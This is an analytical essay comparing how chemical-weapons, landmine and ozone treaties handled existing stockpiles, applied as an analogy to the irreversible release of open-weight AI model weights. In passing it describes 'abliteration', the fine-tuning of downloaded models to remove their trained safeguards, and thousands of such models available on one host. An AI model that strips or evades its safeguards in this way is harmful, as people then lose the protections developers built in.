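# Destroying existing stockpiles and the irreversible release of AI model weights

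## What a treaty inherits when a technology is already in circulation

Treaties that prohibit a weapon or an industrial chemical generally take effect after factories have made large amounts of it. A treaty's existing stock is everything within its scope that people made before it entered into force. A ban on new production does not remove this stock, such as shells in depots or coolant in refrigerators. Drafters must decide separately whether states have to destroy these things or may keep using them until they wear out.

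Drafters of agreements on artificial intelligence face a similar problem, because some developers publish their AI models as files that anyone can download and copy, and a great many of these files are already in circulation. Earlier treaties on chemical weapons, anti-personnel mines and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer also had to deal with large existing stocks, and each handled them differently.

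### Three treaties and the stocks they met

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 member states (OPCW, 2023). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries it out. Article I bars members from developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, retaining, transferring or using chemical weapons (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Article I*). It also requires each state to destroy the weapons it already has, any it abandoned on another member's territory, and its production facilities. Each state must submit declarations within 30 days of the convention taking effect for it (OPCW, *Article I*), and the weapons it reports are its declared stockpile. By 2005, six states had declared more than 71,000 tonnes (OPCW, 2005). The final total was 72,304 tonnes from eight states, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the convention,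 and the last of it was destroyed at a plant in Kentucky in July 2023.

States adopted the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997, and it entered into force on 1 March 1999 (International Campaign to Ban Landmines, *Treaty in Detail*). It covers anti-personnel mines, which a person sets off by presence, proximity or contact, but not mines meant for vehicles, even those rigged to explode if someone tampers with them. The treaty bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines and gives each state four years to destroy its stock, apart from a small number it may keep for training in detection and clearance (United Nations Mine Action Service, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*). Members must report what they hold within 180 days, by type, quantity and, if possible, lot number. Human Rights Watch (1999) estimated that at least 108 countries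 held more than 250 million anti-personnel mines when the treaty took effect.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used as coolants and in making foam, and other chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. In its amended form, *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* limits each state's yearly production and consumption of these chemicals. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so neither limit applies to use. The definition of a controlled substance also excludes any chemical inside a manufactured product, unless the product is only a container for transport or storage. It therefore covers CFC in a drum but not CFC in the pipes of a refrigerator, even when the refrigerator crosses a border. Later amendments lowered the limits on the main CFCs to zero from 1996, with allowances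 for developing countries' basic needs until 2010, but still placed no limit on the CFCs already in equipment.

Specialists use the term "bank" for manufactured chemicals that are held in equipment, foams and storage and have not yet escaped into the air. The evaluation office (GEF IEO) of the Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects, lists the banks in existing equipment among the sectors that states need not phase out.

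### What developers publish when they publish a model

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers, called model weights, with software that does arithmetic on them. Developers set the weights through training, in which a computer works through very large amounts of data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* puts the number of weights in a single model in the billions. Training is the expensive part. Once it ends, the weights are an ordinary computer file, which is enough to run the model on suitable hardware with suitable software.

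The weights of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay with the developer or with companies it has chosen to run the model, and users reach the model only as a service. Requests to Claude pass through computers under Anthropic's oversight, so Anthropic could find and ban accounts that had misused it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as the recent Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and run it on their own machines, where the developer has little view of what they do with it.

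"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many releases described as open include the weights but leave out the training data or the full code. People who download the weights can use and alter the model, but they cannot reproduce it from scratch without the missing parts. This matters for a treaty because publishing one model's weights does not give others the means to train the next model.

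A derivative is a changed version of a released model. Someone may train the model further on new data, which is called fine-tuning and costs very little compared with the original training, or compress it to run on a smaller machine. Both methods produce a new file with its own weights. Some people make derivatives to remove the safeguards that the developer trained in, a practice known as abliteration. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on one website under the search term "abliterated".

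A host is a service that stores model weights for download or runs a model for customers. The best-known host, Hugging Face, held more than 200,000 text-generation models when Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025. A treaty drafter needs to define recall strictly, as the withdrawal of every usable copy, wherever it is. In everyday speech, people might say a host has recalled a model when it takes the file down, but copies may remain elsewhere. Özcan and colleagues believe nobody can withdraw every usable copy of a model after its release.

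### Four questions to ask of any existing stock

Shells, mines, refrigerators and files have little in common physically. What a drafter needs to know about them is nonetheless much the same:

- Can anyone count the stock?
- Does someone answerable hold each item?
- Does removing part of the stock remove a matching part of the capability?
- How hard is it to make again?

Chemical weapons stockpiles came closest to being properly counted. States declared tonnages, inspectors checked the declarations on site, and the total rose by less than two per cent after 2005. The stable total suggests that the count of declared weapons was reliable, but it is much weaker evidence about weapons that governments chose not to declare.

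The numbers for mines were never so firm. Before 1999 the usual estimate of the world's stockpiles was 100 million. Landmine Monitor, the ICBL's research project, judged that dramatically low and put the total at more than 250 million. Another Landmine Monitor edition, *Global stockpiles of antipersonnel mines*, lowered this to between 235 and 240 million. The World Economic Forum's *Two decades later and illegal landmines are still stockpiled* (2019) gave the pre-treaty stock as 160 million. The gap between 250 and 160 million is larger than the number of mines that treaty members have destroyed since, which Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) puts at more than 55 million. We therefore know fairly exactly how many mines members have reported destroying, but not what share of the world's mines that was.

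Nobody kept an inventory of the CFC bank, the gas still held in old equipment, so scientists have to infer its size. *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* (Lickley, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) estimated the bank together with how much CFC was escaping and how long the gas survives in the atmosphere. These quantities depend on one another. If the gas breaks down sooner than scientists had assumed, more of it must be escaping to account for what they measure in the air. Such estimates can change considerably, and *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* found larger banks of the two main CFCs than recent international assessments had suggested.

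A host of published model weights can list the models it stores and record how often people download them. It cannot count the copies made afterward, because a person can copy a downloaded file to any number of disks without telling anyone. Before counting derivatives, a treaty's drafters must also decide whether a compressed or retrained version is a copy of the old model or a new one.

Even a perfect count is of limited use unless someone is accountable for each item. The chemical weapons rules depend heavily on this accountability. Under OPCW's *Article IV*, a state must open its declared weapons to inspectors and may then move them only to a destruction facility, so at every stage one government is responsible for each weapon in a specific place. The mine treaty also makes each state responsible for mines under its jurisdiction or control, so Human Rights Watch can name Greece and Ukraine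 as the members still holding stockpiles in breach of it.

But a treaty binds only the states that join. China and Russia, which do not belong to the Mine Ban Treaty, held more than 70 per cent of the estimated 235–240 million mines. Most of the world's stock was therefore under the control of governments that had no duty under the treaty to destroy it.

CFC banks are more scattered. Their holders include everyone with an old refrigerator and every owner of a building with CFC-blown foam in the walls, and few of them think of themselves as holding a stock. The holders of published weights are at least as dispersed, and most are anonymous. A developer can attach licence terms to a download, which gives it some claim on whoever accepts them, but Özcan and colleagues consider such terms hard to enforce. They cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes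 although the licence expressly forbade it.

Destroying part of a weapons stockpile removes a matching share of the capability. A state that destroys half its mines can lay only half as many, at least until it acquires more, and the destroyed mines will never injure anyone. Similarly, a kilogram of CFCs recovered from a refrigerator and destroyed cannot reach the ozone layer. Partial success is worth having in both cases, roughly in proportion to the amount destroyed, and the parties to a treaty can sensibly measure progress in mines or tonnes.

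Model weights differ from physical stockpiles because a single remaining copy preserves the full capability. If a thousand people hold copies of a model and 999 delete theirs, the last holder can still run it exactly as well as before and can copy it to replace the other 999. Deletion on that scale might make the model harder for a newcomer to find, which may count for something, but it does not make the model weaker. If a treaty's progress were reported as the percentage of copies deleted, that figure would be a poor measure of the capability that remained.

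The mine treaty looks weakest today at preventing mines from being made again. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew from it in 2025 and 2026. Poland now intends to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from domestic manufacturers, and Finland plans to begin producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Non-state groups can make mines too. Landmine Monitor (2025) listed armed groups that had made improvised mines in Colombia, Egypt, Gaza, India, Myanmar and Yemen. It also noted indications from Ukrainian social media, which are weaker evidence, that companies and private individuals in Ukraine were making mines.

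Training a model comparable to an existing one takes specialists, data and a great deal of computing, but copying the existing model's weights takes only enough disk space. How hard a model is to train therefore matters for a treaty about new models, but once a model has been released, what matters is how easily it can be copied.

### Destroying a thing and losing the ability to make it

People still know how to make a weapon after the existing stock has been destroyed. The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention partly addressed this by covering production plants as well as weapons. OPCW reported that by 2005 all declared production facilities were out of operation, and more than three-quarters had been destroyed or converted to peaceful purposes. A state that wanted to rearm would have to rebuild, which takes time and is hard to hide. The chemistry is still in the literature, though.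 When the last declared stockpile was gone, the organisation's Director-General, Fernando Arias, said that preventing the re-emergence of chemical weapons would remain a priority.

The Mine Ban Treaty requires less on this point. It forbids production and asks members to report on any programmes for converting or closing mine factories, but it requires them to destroy only the mines. As early as 1999, Human Rights Watch noted that the United States and Singapore, which were outside the treaty and had made no anti-personnel mines in recent years, reserved the right to resume production at any time. Poland and Finland gave up that right when they joined the treaty and regained it by withdrawing.

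In all these cases, the object and the ability to make it are separate and kept in different places. A mine in a depot is little help to someone who wants to build a mine factory. Model weights largely combine the two, because the file already contains the result of the costly training, and anyone who has it can make more copies, including altered ones, at will. Training a more capable successor still takes data, expertise and large amounts of computing power, which the file does not provide.

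An agreement on AI would therefore need a cut-off date to separate the models it treats as existing stock from those that come under its full rules. For later models, it can borrow a good deal from earlier treaties. For existing ones, whose copies can't be counted or recalled, drafters have to work out which of the old steps (declaring, inspecting, destroying, letting a stock run down in use) would still have any effect, and what an agreement can control instead.

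## Destroying declared stocks under inspection: chemical weapons

Of the three treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention went furthest in eliminating existing weapons, because it required members to destroy their stocks under inspection. Members destroyed everything they declared, though this took 26 years. The United States finished 11 years after the final deadline, Syria's declaration is still incomplete, and the drafters decided to leave a large quantity of old munitions where they were.

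### From declaration to closure

The procedure begins with the 30-day declaration. Under OPCW's *Article III*, even a state with no chemical weapons must declare that it has none. A state that has them must report all those it owns and any others in places under its jurisdiction or control. OPCW's *A. Declarations*, part of the Convention's Verification Annex, lists what the report must contain. For each storage site, the state gives coordinates and a map of the bunkers. For each chemical, it gives the name, the total weight at the site, and the number and size of the shells, bombs or tanks that hold it. The state must also declare empty munitions.

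Some weapons keep two chemicals apart until firing, when they react to form the poison. For these, a state must declare the weight of poison that would form if all of the key ingredient were converted, so it can't reduce its declared total by arguing that the poison doesn't exist yet.

States must also report transfers since 1946 of more than a tonne of any chemical in a year, and name the other country. Inspectors can then cross-check the reports, because if one government reports a shipment, the recipient should have reported it too. The drafters expected some records to be missing, so for transfers before 1970 a state may provide whatever information it still has and explain the gaps.

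The state must have secured its stores by the time it submits the declaration. It may maintain the weapons, but it may not replace the chemical fill or the munition bodies, so the stock ages until it is destroyed.

Inspectors then visit promptly to compare the stock with the declaration. They identify the chemicals, count the munitions, and choose for themselves which items to examine. During the count, they can seal the stores so that any removal would show, and tag individual munitions for later sampling. They then keep returning, and leave monitoring instruments on site, until the store is empty. The state gets 48 hours' notice of a visit but should not be able to predict when one will come.

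Inspectors use these measures to confirm that the declared weapons exist and remain in place, not to search for weapons elsewhere. The Convention has a separate procedure for that, the challenge inspection, which any member can request against another. No member used it in the Convention's first 25 years.

The deadlines for destruction depend on what a weapon contains. The strictest schedule covers Category 1, which means weapons based on the chemicals in the Convention's Schedule 1, such as sarin and mustard agent. The Convention took effect on 29 April 1997, which gives these dates for the states that belonged from the start:

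| Time after entry into force | Date for original members | Category 1 weapons destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | April 2000 | at least 1% |
| 5 years | April 2002 | at least 20% |
| 7 years | April 2004 | at least 45% |
| 10 years | April 2007 | 100% |
| 15 years | April 2012 | 100%, with the longest possible extension |

States had only five years to destroy empty munitions, specialised equipment and weapons based on other chemicals, and had to do so in equal yearly portions.

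The opening target was only one per cent, but a state needed a working plant to meet it. The annex also required the state to finish testing its first plant within two years, so problems with a programme would become apparent early.

Using percentages also helped ease a military worry that a state might disarm faster than its rivals. The annex refers to a principle of "levelling out". If one state has 40,000 tonnes and another has 1,000, destroying 45 per cent of each stock leaves them with 22,000 and 550 tonnes, and the gap shrinks from 39,000 tonnes to 21,450.

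A state that expected to miss an intermediate target could ask for more time, but it still had to meet the next cumulative target on schedule. To extend the final deadline, it had to apply within nine years of the Convention's entry into force. The other members could agree to extend that deadline to at most 15 years after entry into force, and a state granted an extension had to report on its progress every 90 days.

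The annex defines destruction as converting the chemicals "in an essentially irreversible way" into a form unsuitable for producing weapons, and making the munitions permanently unusable. Each state chooses its own method, but the annex bans dumping in water, burial on land and burning in open pits. Governments had used such methods for decades, and these methods leave inspectors with nothing to measure.

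Inspectors first visit a destruction plant at least 240 days before it begins operating, and return at least 60 days before to supervise the installation of their equipment and test it. At least four hours before each shipment leaves the store, the state notifies them in writing of the types and quantities of weapons on board. Inspectors check the shipment when it arrives, then follow the weapons through the plant, in person and with instruments, as far as the chemical end-product and the mangled metal. They can therefore compare the amount that left the store with the amount that went into the process, and a missing pallet would appear as a difference between the two records.

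The state reports each year's results, and OPCW's staff confirm them. Under Article IV of the Convention, the state must certify that all its chemical weapons have been destroyed within 30 days of finishing. Inspectors still have work to do after destruction ends. In July 2023, for example, OPCW said it would continue to monitor the closure of the last two American plants, at Pueblo in Colorado and Blue Grass in Kentucky, including the disposal of their waste.

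States also had to destroy the factories that had made the weapons. Article V, in the copy that Lewik hosts, required them to close the factories within 90 days and begin destroying them within a year, with inspectors checking in between that they stayed closed.

### What eight states destroyed, and when

The 72,304 tonnes that OPCW had verified as destroyed by 7 July 2023 came from states with stocks of very different sizes. The figures below are rounded.

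| State | Declared quantity | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Albania | 16 tonnes | July 2007 |
| South Korea | not published | July 2008 |
| India | just over 1,000 tonnes | March 2009 |
| Syria | 1,300 tonnes | January 2016 (as first declared) |
| Russia | 40,000 tonnes | September 2017 |
| Libya | 26 tonnes of mustard agent, and a larger amount of ingredients | January 2018 |
| Iraq | remnants in two sealed bunkers | March 2018 |
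| United States | 27,800 tonnes | July 2023 |

South Korea asked for anonymity, so official documents refer to it only as "a State Party". Iraq joined in 2009, after the ten-year period had ended. States that join after that must destroy their weapons "as soon as possible", on terms set by the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states that oversees the OPCW's work.

Russia and the United States held more than nine-tenths of all declared chemical weapons, and both finished destroying them late. Both had obtained the longest possible extension, to April 2012, but by then the United States had destroyed about 90 per cent of its stock and Russia a little over 60 per cent.

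Russia was late mostly because it lacked money. It inherited the Soviet arsenal during an economic collapse and did not open its first destruction plant until the end of 2002, so it reached the one per cent target three years late. The Convention makes each state pay for destroying its own weapons and, normally, for the inspections too, but other governments gave Russia a great deal of help. Germany contributed even though it had no chemical weapons of its own when the Convention was concluded. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Milestone along the way to disarmament* (2023) puts Germany's contribution alone at more than €350 million, some of it for building the plants.

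The United States had the money, and in 1985, well before the Convention existed, Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the stock. Disagreement at home over how and where to destroy the weapons slowed the work. They were stored at eight sites on the mainland and one on a Pacific island. Congress barred the Army from moving them across state lines, so each site needed its own plant, environmental permits and the acceptance of its neighbours. The Army preferred incineration, but people living near several of the depots opposed this. In the 1990s Congress told the Pentagon to look for alternatives, which it eventually adopted in Colorado and Kentucky. Both plants began operating after the 2012 deadline.

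In the mid-1980s the Army expected to spend less than $2 billion destroying the stockpile, but press accounts of the finished programme usually put the cost at around $40 billion. Much of the difference comes from building nine plants that local communities would accept, and running some of them far longer than planned.

The treaty gave members no legal way to extend the deadline beyond 2012. At the end of 2011, they decided that the late states should carry on, finish as soon as possible, and accept closer reporting. They didn't expel or penalise anyone. This was probably sensible, though one can call it weak, since the two largest possessors broke the treaty's clearest deadline with little consequence. Both governments were destroying their weapons under inspection, and punishing them would have put that cooperation at risk without speeding up the destruction. The same leniency would have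 been disastrous if Russia or the United States had stopped work and kept its remaining weapons.

### Burning the agent or neutralising it

In the American incineration plants, machines took the munitions apart and drained them. The liquid agent, the explosives and the metal parts then went into separate furnaces. A hot enough furnace breaks down the agent in one step, and the heat also cleans the metal. Residents objected because they worried about what would come out of the chimney, particularly if something went wrong, and the Army's assurances didn't persuade them.

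Neutralisation breaks down the agent by mixing it with hot water or a caustic solution in a closed tank, at a much lower temperature than incineration. Workers can hold the resulting liquid and test it before moving it, but there is a large volume of it, and it is contaminated and needs further treatment. Neutralising mustard agent with water, for example, produces thiodiglycol, which is far less toxic but is on the Convention's lists because it can be turned back into mustard. Explosives and leaking or corroded shells also need separate handling, and the last two American plants added detonation chambers for munitions that their main process could not take apart safely.

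The Convention doesn't favour either method, and inspectors verified both. Incineration is simpler to describe and quicker to finish. Colorado and Kentucky used neutralisation because nearby residents would tolerate it but not incineration, and a slower plant that opens destroys more weapons than a faster one held up in court. A drafter who sets a deadline for destruction should allow for delays from local opposition, which can occur whether or not the government is acting in good faith.

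### What "declared" leaves out

The verified total covers only what governments reported, and Syria is the clearest case of an incomplete list. Syria joined the Convention in September 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, less than two per cent of the world total. It said it had chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to Associated Press (2026). An international operation shipped the chemicals out of the country in 2014 and destroyed them. By the Convention's ordinary measure, Syria had then completed the destruction of its stockpile.

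OPCW's inspectors kept finding things that Syria's declaration did not explain, and Bashar al-Assad's government repeatedly amended it without settling the matter. In 2023 OPCW still could not regard the declaration as accurate and complete, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Its staff had raised 26 issues since 2014, and in February 2026 OPCW reported that seven had been resolved (OPCW, 2026).

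After Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government let inspectors into places they hadn't been able to reach. In June 2025 the OPCW handed the work on Syria's declaration to a new Office of Special Missions. By November 2025 its teams had visited 19 sites, only four of which Syria had declared, according to Alma Center's *Syria's Unresolved Chemical Weapons Threat*. The other 15 didn't necessarily hold weapons, since inspectors went to the places they had doubts about.

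In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several undeclared sites in Syria. They also found documents, according to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026). *Assad's chemical legacy* (Defence24, 2026) attributes a higher count to the Syrian side, which reported more than 70 rockets and bombs, along with raw ingredients for sarin.

In June the government amended the declaration to add a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used in making nerve agents. Two months later, inspectors checked the inventory and watched 42 aerial bombs being destroyed. In the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014. The bombs were empty, so they add nothing to a total measured in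 tonnes of chemicals, but they were still weapons under the Convention, which Syria had joined almost 13 years earlier.

At the same Security Council meeting, Russia's representative argued that OPCW staff had politicised the Syrian file and dragged it out for more than ten years. Some of the open issues may reflect poor records or material lost in the war rather than real weapons. But the inspectors were right to keep the file open, because Assad's government had not declared the bombs found in May.

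Syria's declaration is still incomplete. Nakamitsu told the Council that the remaining issues include "potentially large quantities" of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. Syria's foreign minister has said that landmines, damaged sites, and records that Assad's government hid or destroyed are hindering the work. The Syrian state news agency SANA reported that the OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told the members' annual conference in November 2026 that a team had just identified what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons. Syria's delegation asked for a joint timetable for finishing inspections and destruction, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*.

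Something similar had happened in Libya, where the government that replaced Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 reported mustard-filled shells that he had left off his declaration. In both countries a large hidden stock came to light after the people who had hidden it lost power. Routine inspection helped in Syria by producing a list of discrepancies that inspectors could use to decide where to look, but it could not get them into the sites.

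Under Article IV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that finds chemical weapons after its initial declaration must report, secure and destroy them by the same procedure as declared stocks, and this duty never lapses. A government can therefore correct a predecessor's false declaration without renegotiating the treaty. Any agreement that starts from an inventory needs a similar provision, because the first inventory will probably contain errors.

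### Weapons that the drafters left in the ground and the sea

Some omissions from the total involve no deceit. By the time governments negotiated the Convention, armies had been firing, burying, losing and dumping chemical shells for most of the century. Nobody could have inventoried these shells in 30 days, and the drafters didn't require it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention exempts old and abandoned chemical weapons from the ordinary destruction rules of Article IV and sets separate rules for them. In the English text that Japan's trade ministry, METI, publishes, old chemical weapons are those made before 1925, and those made between 1925 and 1946 that have deteriorated too far to use. Abandoned chemical weapons are those that a state left on another state's territory after 1 January 1925 without its consent.

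A state with old chemical weapons must still report them within 30 days. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires only the available information and, "to the extent possible", the weapons' location, type, quantity and condition. The state may dispose of shells from before 1925 as toxic waste under its national law. It must destroy deteriorated shells from 1925 to 1946 much as it would a modern stockpile, although the Executive Council can relax the timetable if that does not endanger the Convention's purpose.

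These rules suit countries such as Belgium and France, where farmers and builders still regularly turn up shells from the First World War. Their governments hold no hidden arsenal, and they don't know how many shells are left, so a percentage target would be meaningless.

The Convention requires a state that abandoned chemical weapons in another country to pay for destroying them, and the other country has to cooperate. The largest case is the munitions that Japanese forces left in China at the end of the Second World War. Japan has been recovering and destroying them for years and has missed more than one agreed completion date. When the OPCW announced in 2023 that all declared stockpiles had been destroyed, its Director-General noted that old and abandoned weapons still had to be recovered and destroyed.

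Article III, paragraph 2, and Article IV, paragraph 17, of the Chemical Weapons Convention let a state choose whether to declare and destroy chemical weapons that were buried on its territory before 1 January 1977 and remain buried, or that were dumped at sea before 1 January 1985. Weapons left undeclared under this exemption are part of the existing stock in the ordinary sense, but the declared total of 72,304 tonnes does not include them.

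The exemption for buried weapons, however, lasts only while they remain in the ground, so a state that digs them up must declare and destroy them. The exemption for weapons dumped at sea has no such condition. As India's National Authority CWC's *Information About the Convention* notes, a state must declare weapons that it buried or dumped after the cut-off dates. Both dates fell years before the Convention opened for signature in 1993, so no government could dump its stock in response to the draft and claim the exemption. The clause lifts only the duties to declare and destroy, so Article I's general ban on using chemical weapons still applies to a shell recovered from the seabed.

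The drafters had practical reasons for exempting this stock. Records of the dumping were poor, and raising corroded shells could injure people and release the contents. A duty to clear the seabed might also have kept some states from joining the convention. But the exemption has become harder to defend as trawlers, cables and pipelines reach the dumped weapons. Zanders, in *Sea-Dumped CW and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes how growing economic activity is disturbing dump sites that used to be remote, making human contact with the munitions increasingly likely.

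### Why verified destruction was possible

Destruction under inspection depended most on an accountable government holding each declared weapon in a guarded place that inspectors could visit. Inspectors who watched a plant destroy a shell also knew that no copy of it remained elsewhere, which nobody can know about a deleted file.

Events in Syria after December 2024 suggest that cooperation mattered almost as much. The Convention's text and the organisation carrying it out stayed the same. The main change was that the government stopped obstructing the inspectors, who within 18 months had found weapons that had eluded them for a decade. The end of most of the fighting presumably helped too, so the finds can't be credited to cooperation alone. Still, stricter declaration requirements seem very unlikely to have achieved the same result under Assad.

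Inspection mattered more for trust between cooperating states. Russia and the United States destroyed the world's two largest chemical arsenals over many years, and each could see through the OPCW that the other was doing so. Neither would likely have destroyed its whole arsenal on the other's word. The mine treaty set its members a deadline without creating an inspectorate, but great powers have never relied on anti-personnel mines to balance each other.

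The next factor was money. Russia would have taken longer without foreign help, and Albania, which finished first, relied on American funds. The deadlines helped by forcing states to build plants and explain delays in public, but they didn't solve Russia's financial problems or persuade people in Kentucky to accept an incinerator.

Finally, the drafters limited the strict procedure to weapons for which it could work. If they had required every state to account for every shell in the Baltic or under the fields of Flanders, some members would have been in breach from the first day with no way to correct it. Exempting those shells allowed the drafters to demand complete destruction of the weapons governments controlled, which were also the ones an army could most readily have used.

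## Destroying stocks to a national deadline: anti-personnel mines

Under the Mine Ban Treaty, each government destroys its own mines by a fixed date and tells the other members when it has finished. Unlike at a chemical weapons plant, no international inspectors watch. Nearly every member with mines to destroy has destroyed them, but Greece and Ukraine are more than 15 years late. Five other countries have left the treaty and want to acquire mines again.

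### How the procedure works

The four-year limit, set in Article 4, runs from the day the treaty takes effect for each state. The treaty sets no intermediate targets and prescribes no method of destruction. A state can apply for more time to clear its minefields but not to destroy its stockpiles, so a state that misses the stockpile deadline is in breach until it finishes.

Article 7 requires each member, after its first declaration, to report by 30 April each year on the previous calendar year. The report lists the mines the member still holds, those it has destroyed and those it has kept for training. Article 3 limits the training mines to the "minimum number absolutely necessary", but each government decides what that number is.

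A member that doubts another's conduct can request clarification through the United Nations Secretary-General under Article 8, and the members can vote to send a fact-finding mission. Thailand requested clarification in July 2025, after mines injured several of its soldiers near the Cambodian border, and said Cambodian troops had laid them recently. Cambodia replied that the mines were old and that there had been no credible independent investigation. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), a mine expert who looked at pictures of the mines thought they had been in the ground for a few months at most. That dispute concerned mines in use, but a dispute about a stockpile would also be one government's word against another's until the members agreed to send a mission.

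Landmine Monitor, which campaigners run, is the nearest thing to an inspectorate. Its researchers say it is neither a technical verification system nor a formal inspection regime, and for stockpiles they rely mainly on governments' own reports. They can notice that a figure hasn't changed for years or that a report is missing, but they can't count the mines in storage themselves.

This arrangement is reasonable because a government gains little by secretly keeping anti-personnel mines. It would have to lay them to get any benefit, and people tend to find out about minefields. Inspections would also have slowed down the states with the least to destroy. Inspectors of chemical weapons plants have to start work months before destruction begins, whereas an army can blow up a few thousand ordinary mines on a firing range in much less time.

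The drawback is that members depend on each government to know what mines it has and report them. In 2020, The Gambia reported finding 3,000 mines it hadn't known about. More than five years after the discovery, it still hadn't told the other members what had happened to the mines, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Preliminary Observations on Stockpile Destruction and the Retention of Anti-Personnel Mines* (2025), a paper by the president of the members' annual meeting.

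### What members destroyed and what remains

Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Stockpile Destruction and Mines Retained to the Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) calls compliance with the duty to destroy stockpiles generally excellent, and the results mostly support that. In November 2026 Human Rights Watch reported, from the latest Landmine Monitor, that 94 countries had finished destroying their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines. Of the treaty's 162 members, 157 say they have no stockpile, but 67 members had nothing to destroy in the first place. The count of 94 was the same a year earlier, before any withdrawal took effect, so it presumably still includes countries that have since left.

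Members keep far fewer mines for training than they have destroyed. The president's paper put the number kept at 115,078 in June 2025, about 0.2 per cent of the number destroyed, and listed 60 states that held them. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines counted 62 states. Finland had the most, with 15,509, followed by Bangladesh with 12,050 and Sri Lanka with 6,121.

Some states clearly use these mines for their stated purpose. Sri Lanka, for example, has reduced its holding from more than 21,000. But Bangladesh last reported using any in 2013, and 18 states had provided no information on their training mines for at least two years. Yemen's government says it doesn't know what happened to its mines, because the Houthi movement controls the capital. The campaign argues that keeping mines for years without using them could amount to stockpiling. Iraq and Japan are replacing live mines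 with inert or simulated ones in some of their training, which suggests that many states could manage with fewer live mines.

Finland is the most awkward case because it kept thousands of live mines under an exemption meant for demining, then left the treaty that restricted their use. The mines would cover little of a border more than 1,300 kilometres long, but drafters who allow an exemption for research or training should decide what happens to the exempted items if a state withdraws.

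Countries outside the treaty have many more mines. The campaign estimates that they hold fewer than 50 million in total: 26.5 million in Russia, about 6 million in Pakistan, 4 to 5 million in India, under 5 million in China and 3 million in the United States. In 1999 it put the non-members' total at about 160 million. Several of these governments have destroyed obsolete mines since then, but much of the apparent decline may be a correction to the estimate for China. The campaign once estimated China's stock at 110 million, and in 2014 China said it had fewer than 5 million. If the 1999 total included the old Chinese estimate, that revision would explain nearly all of the decline. The campaign doesn't know how China counted, for instance whether a canister of small scatterable mines counts as one mine or many.

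### Greece's stalled contract

Greece had to destroy 1,568,167 mines by 1 March 2008. At the end of 2024 it still had 261,347.

Greece relied on contractors abroad to destroy its mines. In October 2014 an explosion killed 15 people at a Bulgarian plant where workers were dismantling them. Problems with environmental compliance later halted the programme again, with 343,413 mines left. Greece's contractor, Hellenic Defence Systems, then arranged for a company in Croatia to do the work. That company destroyed 8,475 mines in 2023 and 73,591 in 2024, and the Greek army's contract called for the work to be finished by the end of May 2025.

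Instead, Greece paused the programme at the start of 2025 while the company improved its facilities. By mid-May it had reported destroying only 2,293 more mines, which left 259,054. Even at the 2024 rate, destroying these would take another three and a half years. At the members' 2025 meeting, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines complained that Greece still could not give a completion date, and a year later it was still in breach.

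The president's paper accepts that Greece never meant to break the treaty and that the causes were beyond its control. The claim about intent is easy to believe, since Greece has destroyed five-sixths of its stock and reports regularly on the rest. After 17 years, it is harder to accept that the causes were beyond Greece's control, because a government can choose its contractor and replace one that fails. The president could only ask for a realistic plan with costs and milestones. An inspectorate could not have destroyed the mines either, but it might have examined the plants and warned members earlier that Greece's dates were unrealistic.

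### Ukraine and the PFM mine

Ukraine's deadline was 1 June 2010. It has destroyed 3,438,948 mines, slightly more than half its stock, and reports that 3,364,433 remain. All but 605 of these belong to the PFM series, a Soviet design that is unusually difficult to destroy.

Soldiers can dispose of many ordinary mines by removing the fuze and then burning or detonating the explosive. This method doesn't work for the PFM, a small, winged plastic mine that aircraft and rockets scatter in large numbers. Pressure on its body sets off the liquid explosive inside. Workers can't safely separate the fuze from the explosive, so they have to destroy the mine whole, often still packed in its dispenser with the charge that throws it out. The explosive also gives off toxic chlorine compounds when it burns. Blowing up millions of these mines in the open would poison the surroundings, so a state needs a closed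 furnace that can withstand repeated explosions and filter the gases.

Few countries have such equipment, and it is expensive. Belarus had more than three million PFM mines and the same 2008 deadline as Greece. It finished in 2017, after the European Union had paid for a suitable plant. The task is therefore possible, but four years was never realistic. The deadline depends on when a state joined the treaty, regardless of what is in its stockpile.

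Ukraine suspended its destruction programme in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, and says it will destroy the mines once the fighting ends and it has recovered its territory. Some of the depots are under Russian occupation and others have come under missile attack, so Ukraine can't check its stocks, and nobody knows how many of the mines still exist or who holds them. Ukraine has reported the same total since 2020, and that figure now shows only what it had before the invasion.

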